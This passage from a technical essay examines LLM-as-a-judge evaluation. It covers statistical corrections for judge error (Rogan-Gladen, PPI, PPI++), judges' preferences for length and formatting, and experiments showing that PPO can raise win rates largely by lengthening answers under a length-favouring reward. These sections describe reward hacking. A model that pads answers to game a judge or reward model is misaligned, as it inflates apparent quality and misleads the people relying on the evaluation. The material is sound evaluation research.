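This is a straight line with slope q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose choices are unrelated to people's. All three judges in the table have J = 0.3, so a ten-point change in the human win rate changes the reported win rate by three points. Since J can't exceed 1, a judge with the same error rates for two models can't widen the gap between their win rates.

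That helps explain the AlpacaFarm result in which PPO gained ten points with simulated annotators and none with people. If both figures describe the same PPO model, no single pair of error rates could produce this result. The judge must have made different errors on the PPO model's answers than on the SFT model's, and those errors favoured PPO.

### Correcting the figure with a small human sample

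If researchers can measure the judge's errors, they can remove them. They pick some prompts at random, collect human choices on those, and use the judge alone for the rest. Suppose the judge that favours long answers has compared A and B on 1,000 prompts and reported 55%. On another 200 prompts, there are both human and judge choices:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
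| People prefer A | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| People prefer B | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is, solves the judge-error formula for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1 - \hat q_0)}$$

The hats mark estimates. The table gives q₁ = 70/100 and q₀ = 60/100, so the corrected win rate is (0.55 − 0.40)/(0.70 − 0.40) = 0.15/0.30 = 50%, which is right. But dividing by 0.30 magnifies any error in the inputs. If the judge had picked B on 65 of the 100 prompts in the second row instead of 60, q₀ would be 0.65 and the estimate would rise to 57%, a change of seven points from five of the 200 choices.

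Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average bias directly, without estimating its error rates. On the 200 labelled prompts, the judge chose A 55% of the time and people chose it 50% of the time, so the judge overstates A's win rate by five points. Subtracting this from the judge's 55% on the other 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of 50%.

Its refinement, PPI++, starts from the human win rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

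$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here Ȳ is the human win rate on the labelled prompts, and the bracket is the judge's win rate on the remaining prompts minus its win rate on the labelled ones. This difference indicates whether the labelled prompts happened to be unusually good or bad for A. The weight λ sets how much the difference changes the estimate. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the weight that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.25 for this judge. If the judge's win rate on the remaining prompts were 57% instead of 55%, the estimate would rise by half a percentage point.

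The standard variance formulas give the following 95% margins of error when the true win rate is 50%. The last column is for a much better judge, right 90% of the time in both directions:

| Method | Estimate with the length-favouring judge | Margin (points) | Margin with the 90% judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 55% | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 50% | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
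| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | ±24.2 | ±6.5 |
| PPI | 50% | ±8.7 | ±5.4 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.7 | ±4.7 |

With the length-favouring judge, only the narrowest interval misses the true value. Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better, matching the precision of 216 human labels, so the judge's 1,000 extra comparisons add only as much precision as 16 more human labels would. With the 90% judge, PPI++ is as precise as about 430 human labels.

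Lee and colleagues work out that, given unlimited judge comparisons, Rogan-Gladen beats using people alone only if a judge that is equally accurate in both directions is right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case of a 50% win rate. Arawjo's rule of thumb for PPI++ is that the squared correlation between judge and human choices should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. For a judge that is equally accurate in both directions and a win rate near 50%, those thresholds correspond to agreement with people on about 82% and 72% of pairs. The length-favouring judge has a squared correlation of 0.09.

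A judge that outputs probabilities may rank answers sensibly but still give 0.8 to answers that only 60% of people prefer. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labelled sample to rescale such scores before applying the correction. They note that the method is already unbiased without rescaling, whatever fixed score it starts from, so a bad score only makes the estimate less precise. In simulations and on real data, the rescaled version often beat ordinary PPI and performed about as well as PPI++ or better.

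### How the corrections performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 on 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, running the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true values of θ. Intervals from the uncorrected judge almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every value of θ.

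A further test of win rates used Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the votes were used to measure the judge's errors, and the rest gave the true win rate. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect an eight-point lead.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. The simulated judges were right 60%, 70% or 80% of the time, whichever label was correct. The corrected 90% intervals all had roughly the right coverage but differed greatly in width. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

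Their test on real votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and 10% of votes served as the labelled sample in each of 1,000 splits:

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
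| PPI++ | about 90% | 27–30 |

The uncorrected judge had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. A Rogan-Gladen interval 76 points wide has excellent coverage because it includes most possible win rates. PPI++ looks best, but 10% of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have contributed nothing.

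*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found similar results with judges whose ratings correlated only weakly with people's. Applying the correction at full weight made estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as those from human labels alone. With a tuned weight, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.02, and coverage was 92% to 96%. The judges' uncorrected ratings were still biased, by 1.4 rating points for one judge.

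Arawjo constructed a case in which a judge's bias toward longer text hides a real improvement. A student builds a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, then adds instructions to make the feedback plainer and shorter. In simulated data for 60 interviews, the new feedback is truly better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. But the judge also adds points for length, and Arawjo set this bias to almost cancel the gain. The difference in the judge's scores, new minus old, is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the student would conclude that the instructions had failed.

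The student then labels 15 items by hand for each version. The judge's agreement with these labels looks excellent: 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the PPI correction puts the new feedback 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 random repetitions, the average gain was 0.24 points using the raw judge and 1.46 after correction, and the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time. Arawjo chose the size of the bias, so the case shows that a judge can hide a gain this way, but not how often this happens.

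The opposite error, a false positive, occurred in real data. Arawjo had six model judges score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges' average scores agreed fairly well with the human scores (weighted kappa = 0.66), but a standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). After a correction using 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays, it gave a false positive 5% of the time, the expected rate for a test at the 5% level.

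If the judge is weak, asking people may be simpler. Detecting a true 58% win rate with 80% probability takes about 300 human comparisons, which cost about $90 at AlpacaFarm's crowdworker price and $300 to $3,000 or more at Lambert's 2026 prices. That is cheap for one final comparison, but not for every version of a model during tuning.

### When the measured error rates are wrong

Both corrections require researchers to label a random sample of prompts. If they label only the pairs that look interesting, the judge's error rate on those pairs may not match its error rate on the rest. Arawjo adds that researchers must not use the same labels to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will then agree with those labels unusually often and the correction will be too small.

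Labelling fresh pairs for every new model is expensive, and measuring the judge once and reusing the result would avoid this. Simulations by Lee and colleagues partly support doing so. They varied the human win rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set, and Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased but PPI did not. This supports reusing the measurement with Rogan-Gladen as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same from one model to another.

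A judge's error rates often differ from one pair of models to another. Chen and colleagues estimated that when people preferred Claude Opus 4's opponent, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time if the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash (q₀ = 0.74), but only 44% of the time if it was Qwen3-235B (q₀ = 0.44). Each estimate rests on only a few dozen votes, so the true difference may be smaller. People preferred Claude to Qwen 45% of the time, but if the estimates are taken at face value, the judge would report about 62%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the Gemini pair would give 84%, which is further from 45% than the uncorrected 62%.

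Fiedler found a real reversal with a judge that graded answers as correct or incorrect. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
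| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong answer much worse. PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ, but the shared correction can be wrong even when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was within sampling error and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen.

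Error rates vary partly because some pairs are harder to judge than others. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, its accuracy rose from 66% for answers close in quality to 94% for answers far apart. Error rates measured on a mixed set of models will therefore be too low for a PPO model and the SFT model it came from, whose answers are closer in quality.

The corrections treat human labels as the truth, but these labels also contain errors. In AlpacaFarm, one person agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. If individuals disagree with the majority 34% of the time, whichever response it prefers, and the majority prefers A on 60% of prompts, single votes will give A a win rate of only about 53%. A correction based on single votes would estimate the 53% rather than the 60%. More votes per prompt would bring the estimate closer to the majority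 view, but would not fix mistakes that most people share, such as trusting a confident answer that is wrong.

Length can also change the error rates within a single comparison. The judge may be accurate when two answers are equally long but inaccurate when one is twice as long as the other. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating q₁ and q₀ separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the win rate within each group, and then averaging the corrected rates. Each group needs its own human labels, so the 200 in the example above would have to be divided among the groups.

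## When a preference for longer answers is a bias

A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily making mistakes, because longer answers are sometimes better. Researchers nonetheless use "length bias" for at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Longer answers win more often | The judge picks the longer answer in more than half of all pairs |
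| Added length helps even when the content stays the same | A padded answer beats the original |
| The judge favours length more than people do | On the same pairs, the judge picks the longer answer more often than people do |
| The judge favours length more than is good for the reader | The judge wrongly picks the longer answer more often than it wrongly picks the shorter one, going by which answer serves the reader better |

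The first claim describes a preference for longer answers but leaves open whether it is justified. The other three describe biases relative to the content of the answers, human preference and the reader's interests.

Three pairs of answers show how these come apart:

- Someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. One answer says yes. The longer one adds that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys, so they should ask a pharmacist first.
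- Someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer says Canberra. The longer one says so three times in different words.
- Someone who wants only a date asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. One answer says 1889. The longer one adds the tower's height, its builder and the price of a ticket.

Now imagine a test set of 100 such pairs, with 60 like the first, 20 like the second and 20 like the third. The table counts the pairs in which people and three invented judges pick the longer answer:

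| | Needed caveat (60 pairs) | Padding (20 pairs) | Unrequested detail (20 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 2 | 14 | 70 |
| Judge A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge B | 54 | 2 | 14 | 70 |
| Judge C | 30 | 18 | 2 | 50 |

Judge A always picks the answer that serves the reader better. It picks the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, but it has none of the three biases. Judge B always makes the same choice as people, so it can't favour length more than they do, and it rejects nearly all the padded answers. But it wrongly picks the longer answer 16 times and the shorter one only 6 times, so it favours length more than is good for the reader. Judge C picks the longer answer exactly half the time, less often than people do, so its total alone would suggest that length has no effect on it. But it picks 18 of the 20 padded answers.

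A judge can also be right to favour longer answers more than people do. If people skimmed past the caveats and chose the answers containing them in only 30 of the 60 pairs, their total for longer answers would drop to 46. Judge A would then pick the longer answer more often than people do, and readers would benefit.

### How often longer answers win

Judges released in 2026 still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. Each place gained means beating one more of the seven rival answers, so this is a win rate about 19 percentage points higher. In simulated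 consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.7 to 3.0 places, depending on how many turns the judges saw.

The researchers compared how the same judge ranked answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The preference for longer answers therefore isn't fully explained by better models writing more. But nobody varied the length while holding the content fixed, so the judges may have preferred a model's longer answers because they covered more. The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, so there is no human ranking to compare with the judges'.

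When models differ greatly, those with longer answers can have lower win rates. In AlpacaFarm, LLaMA 7B wrote the longest answers, averaging 951 characters, and finished last. GPT-4 finished first with answers about half as long.

Answer length may have determined one of AlpacaFarm's rankings. Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and human judges gave ChatGPT a slightly lower win rate than a PPO model with only 7 billion parameters. The researchers think the limit probably explains this result. Without the limit, and with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

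### Adding length without adding content

To test whether length itself sways a judge, researchers have to lengthen an answer without changing its content. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version in front of the old one, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it picked the padded answer over the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

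Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similar test on five later models. Each of the 50 questions had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter, so +1 means it always picked the longer and −1 means it always picked the shorter. If ties count as half a win, a score of b gives the longer answers a win rate of (1 + b)/2, so a score of +0.40 is a win rate of 70%.

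A judge might also pick longer answers because they are usually more complete. To test this separately, Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of its length. The longer version contains more, so the judge should pick it.

| Judge | Length score, simple prompt | Length score, step-by-step prompt | Length score, step-by-step prompt with criteria | Complete answer chosen over the cut one, simple prompt (%) |
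|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones. With only fifty pairs, the 95% margin of error on each score is up to about 0.28, so the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clear, but Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on the cut answers, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

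The expanded answers weren't pure padding either. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, and in 16 of the 50 pairs its "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. Since Gemini failed to lengthen about a third of the answers, it may also have added or dropped content.

Four of the five length scores rose with each of the two longer prompts, even though these asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, which ought to make it more careful. One of the prompts also listed criteria that included completeness, but GPT-4o's score rose almost as much without the list. The prompt with the list, run with the answers in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same change also moved Claude towards longer answers, which is not surprising if people favour them too.

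Yang and colleagues used cruder padding, a fixed string of harmless, generic text. They tested judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. They give no formula for the measure, so we can't put it on the same scale as Soumik's scores.

Stronger judges did better in both this test and the repeated-list test. Soumik's results don't follow this pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher length score than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The kind of padding may explain the difference, because a stock phrase or a repeated list is easier to spot than fluent elaboration, which looks like a fuller answer.

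### Do judges favour length more than people do?

In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time. Dubois and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulator reproduces human taste in style.

A judge and a person can pick the longer answer about equally often and still disagree on many individual pairs. If they pick it at these rates but otherwise choose independently, they will agree on 0.62 × 0.64 + 0.38 × 0.36 of pairs, or 53%, which is barely better than guessing. The person might be choosing answers with useful detail while the judge chooses padded ones, and the rates would look the same.

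The two-point gap is also too small to explain the ten-point gain from PPO that appeared in the simulated judges' preferences but not in people's. If the gap were the same on every pair, it could change a single win rate by at most two points and the difference between two win rates by at most four. So if length explains that gain, the simulated judges must have favoured length much more in the PPO model's answers than they did on average.

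A study of spoken conversation found a similar gap for one judge and the opposite for another. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, had people and three model judges compare replies from speech models:

| Judge | Longer reply chosen (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5 | 53.6–59.3 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6 | 56.7–60.6 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1 | 55.2–59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | 50.1–53.9 |

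The researchers conclude that model judges overvalue length, citing a bias of 17.3 points against 12.9 for people. The 17.3 is for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone. Bias here is the share of longer replies chosen minus the share of shorter ones, which doubles the gap. By the rates in the table, Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer reply only 2.1 points more often than people did, and the intervals overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed most clearly from people, choosing the longer reply 4.5 points less often. The judges also made more comparisons than the people did, so the rates come from different sets of pairs.

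Another comparison with people comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in its usual way, then again with prompts asking for a concise or a detailed answer. A further prompt asked for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical. Each version competed with the usual answers, and both people and GPT-4 judged the results:

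| Version of the answer | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Win rate, people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 66.7 |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50 points with the judge and by 51 with people, so the judge did not favour longer answers more than people did. The judge gave all three versions, including the concise one, a win rate three to five points higher than people did.

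An average like this can hide individual pairs where the judge favors length too much. One instruction in the same study asked whether a tweet was offensive. The researchers wrote a deliberately redundant answer of more than 500 words to compete with a much shorter one. GPT-4 picked the long answer, while people picked the short one. This is a single example, chosen to make a point, but it shows that the judge can reward detail nobody asked for.

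### Length as a sign of information

Hu and colleagues propose that judges respond to the information in an answer, and that length matters because longer answers usually contain more of it. They write the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as a judge e sees it, as

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. H is information mass, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction does not already determine. The judge picks the answer with the higher Q. On this account, the ibuprofen caveat should help because it adds information, and repeating "Canberra" should not. The ticket prices add information, but they may lower the answer's desirability if the judge notices they are irrelevant.

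The researchers tested each term separately, with GPT-4 as the writer, the baseline and the judge. First they changed desirability while keeping entropy roughly constant. Answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic lost clearly to the usual ones, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Repeating the same answer three times also lowered the win rate, while prompts asking for relevant or logical answers raised it. Then they changed the amount of information with the concise and detailed prompts, and the win rate rose with entropy.

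The pasted answers are the best evidence for the information account, because they are three times as long and contain nothing new. But they also look broken, and a judge could reject them for that reason. The repeated lists from 2023 contained nothing new either, yet two of the three judges nearly always preferred them because they were reworded. The information account doesn't predict that, unless those judges mistook new wording for new information.

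Comparing concise and detailed answers can't show whether a judge is responding to entropy or to word count, because the researchers' measurements show that the two rise together in ordinary answers. A prompt that asks for thorough coverage may also make an answer more relevant or more accurate. Judges don't always penalize unrelated detail, either. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which long clinical answers kept their high scores even when matched with unrelated questions.

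### Completeness or a shortcut

The best argument for not correcting a length preference is that it reflects something readers want. A question rarely spells out everything the person needs, and a longer answer is more likely to include it. Extra sentences also do less harm than a missing warning, because readers can skip them. People choose longer answers too, by margins close to those of model judges. A judge that ignored length entirely might lose a useful clue and overrate short, incomplete answers.

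The argument for preferring longer answers weakens as answers grow. Du and colleagues found that very short spoken replies scored badly, but beyond a minimum length, longer replies were often repetitive or drifted off topic.

Length can become a poor guide to quality once a model learns to write longer answers. When models haven't been trained to write at length, their longer answers tend to say more. Training changes this if the reward model, like the judge, favors longer answers. Hu and colleagues scored the concise, usual and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. PPO can raise such scores by making answers longer, which is easier for a model to learn than new knowledge. The win rate would then rise because the answers looked more complete.

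Even a prompt can exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the average win rates of four models by 16 to 23 points across six sets of instructions, without any training. The judge may have favoured these answers without their being better, or the prompt may have drawn better answers from the same models. The study's human comparison supports the second explanation for GPT-4, the only model it covered, because people preferred the new answers nearly as often as the judge did.

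Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the extra words contain, and we can't determine that from preferences alone. People may also choose an answer that looks thorough over one that would help them more. To find out whether the length helps the reader, someone, ideally an expert with time to read the answer, has to check it against the question.

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgements of this kind for outputs averaging over 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one task, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The answer spent most of its roughly 12,000 tokens on software commands and general background, and only a few sentences on the direction of the field, which was the user's problem. Qwen3-Max,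 one of the judges, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another answer, of about 14,000 tokens, explained the wrong technology, and the same judge gave it 8.85 against a human score of 5.37.

The researchers picked out these failures, so the examples don't show how often a judge makes such mistakes. No one tested whether the judge would have scored a shorter version of either answer lower. Across the whole benchmark, judges' accuracy generally fell with length for research reports in their original format, scientific surveys and long chains of reasoning, but not for creative writing or medical reviews.

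The most useful way to check a PPO model's gain over its SFT baseline is to train another model only for length and see how much of the gain it reproduces. Singhal and colleagues did this with PPO.

### Formatting can matter more than length

Longer answers often come with headings, bullet points and bold type, and these can sway a judge on their own. Soumik paired 50 formatted answers with the same content in plain prose and showed each pair in both orders. The score works as before, with +1 for a judge that always picks the formatted answer:

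| Judge | Formatting score | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the larger effect on every judge except Llama. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, formatted answers had a win rate of 88% over unformatted answers with the same content. The preference for formatting was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists may help the reader, and weakest for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's formatting score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60, but did not reduce their length scores.

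Soumik and one volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs themselves and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to set a human standard, especially since they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. In AlpacaFarm, people chose answers containing lists more often than the simulated annotators did, 69% of the time compared with 63%. The answers with lists also differed in content from those without, so the AlpacaFarm figures don't isolate the effect of formatting.

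PPO can change length and formatting together. For example, the PPO model's numbered list of the causes of stress was several times as long as the SFT model's answer. If a judge preferred the list, correcting for length would not remove the effect of the numbering from the win rate.

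## What happened when length was the only reward

To find out how much of PPO's win rate could come from length, Singhal and colleagues kept the PPO procedure but replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in an answer. If a model trained this way wins as often as one trained with a reward model, the win rate is no evidence that the second model learned anything beyond length from its reward model. It may have, but other evidence would be needed to show it.

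### Three datasets and a reward that ignores the question

Every model in the experiment started from LLaMA 7B. The researchers trained on three sets of preference pairs, which differ in where the preferences came from:

| Dataset | Prompts | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Preferred answer is the longer one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open-ended questions | Human annotators | 19,600 | 55.7 |
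| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Users' upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6 |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | A model told to write good and bad answers | 40,000 | 63.1 |

For each dataset, they trained a reward model and ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps. They then compared the resulting model with the SFT model on 500 new prompts, using 12 of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators as judges.

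Length-only PPO uses this reward instead:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. If the target is 200 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 100 or 300 tokens scores 0.5. The prompt does not appear in the formula, so 200 tokens on the wrong subject score as well as 200 tokens that answer the question. The KL penalty still discourages the model from reaching the target with gibberish.

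A second control needed no training. The SFT model answered each prompt eight times, and the researchers kept the longest answer.

### The win rates

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, win rate against SFT (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Length-only PPO, win rate against SFT (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Longest of eight SFT answers, win rate against SFT (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |
| Average length, SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
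| Average length, standard PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Length-only PPO's win rate was within two points of standard PPO's on all three datasets. On WebGPT it was 56%, compared with 58% for standard PPO, so rewarding length alone reproduced six of the eight points by which standard PPO exceeded 50%. On the other two datasets, length-only PPO did slightly better than standard PPO.

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the small gaps between the two kinds of PPO could easily be due to chance. The margins are also too wide to show that the two perform equally well. If we treat the results as independent, standard PPO could be up to eight points better on WebGPT.

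The first version of the paper also compares the two PPO models directly, which is a sharper test. Length-only PPO scored 48% against standard PPO on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. Only the Stack result differs clearly from 50%. Both models beat the SFT model about equally often on Stack, so the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a score of about 51% for length-only PPO, but the judge preferred standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

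On Stack, then, PPO models learned something from the learned reward that they did not learn from length alone, but the win rates against SFT didn't show it, perhaps because the SFT baseline was weak. One of the SFT model's answers on Stack was a list of three links with almost no text. Any model that writes a real answer will beat that, so such prompts can't separate a good PPO model from a mediocre one.

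### Why the longest of eight did worse

Length-only PPO's wins on WebGPT and RLCD don't seem to come from longer answers alone. Picking the longest of several SFT answers helped little or not at all there, although the chosen answers were often longer than those from length-only PPO. The gap between the two methods was 8 points on WebGPT and 12 on RLCD, which sampling error is unlikely to explain.

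Singhal and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is responsible. A policy trained with length-only PPO has to produce longer answers that are still fairly likely under the SFT model. Developing the answer further may be an easier way to do this than padding it, even though the reward depends only on length.

I don't think the penalty can be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers also stays close to the SFT model. Picking one of n samples by any rule gives a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.2 for eight samples. How the extra length comes about may matter more. The longest of eight samples is often long by accident, for instance because it repeats itself or drifts off topic. PPO updates the model over thousands of answers, so the model can learn to write a fuller answer from the first sentence.

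Stack is the exception. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the SFT model won 57% of the time there, almost as often as either PPO model. If some of the SFT model's answers were nearly empty, choosing the longest would reliably avoid them.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues also asked how much of the rise in the reward score came from longer answers. They sorted the answers of the SFT and PPO models into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards of the two models within each bucket. Answers in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so length can't explain much of the difference. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket:

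$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, N is the total number of answers, and each r̄ is a model's average reward in that bucket.

Suppose there are only two buckets, and each model has answered 100 prompts:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
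| SFT | 80 answers, average reward 0 | 20 answers, average reward 1.0 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 20 answers, average reward 0.3 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Gain within the bucket | 0.3 | 0.1 | |

The total gain is 0.74. Each bucket holds 100 of the 200 answers, so the non-length gain is half of 0.3 plus half of 0.1, or 0.20, which is 27% of the total. The other 0.54 comes from the 60 answers that moved into the long bucket, where rewards were already higher.

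On the real data, the share varied widely:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the total (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| Share with a tripled KL penalty (%) | 15.1 | 56.5 | 19.1 |

Stack has the largest non-length share and is also where standard PPO beat length-only PPO head to head. Its answers had less room to get longer, because the SFT model's answers were already near the length limit used in training. The exact shares may be off, because the average rewards listed elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, which don't match those in the table.

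The WebGPT figure describes the reward model's scores, which were not part of the judge's input, so it does not prove that 98% of PPO's advantage there was due to length. The 98% also includes the effect of everything else that comes with a longer answer, including any useful facts in the extra sentences.

The reward models relied on length more than the data alone would suggest. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence on each training pair over several rounds of training. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. Where the models were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, including on most of the pairs they got wrong. A small number of easy, length-related examples seems to have shaped much of the reward.

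### Attempts to get the gain without the length

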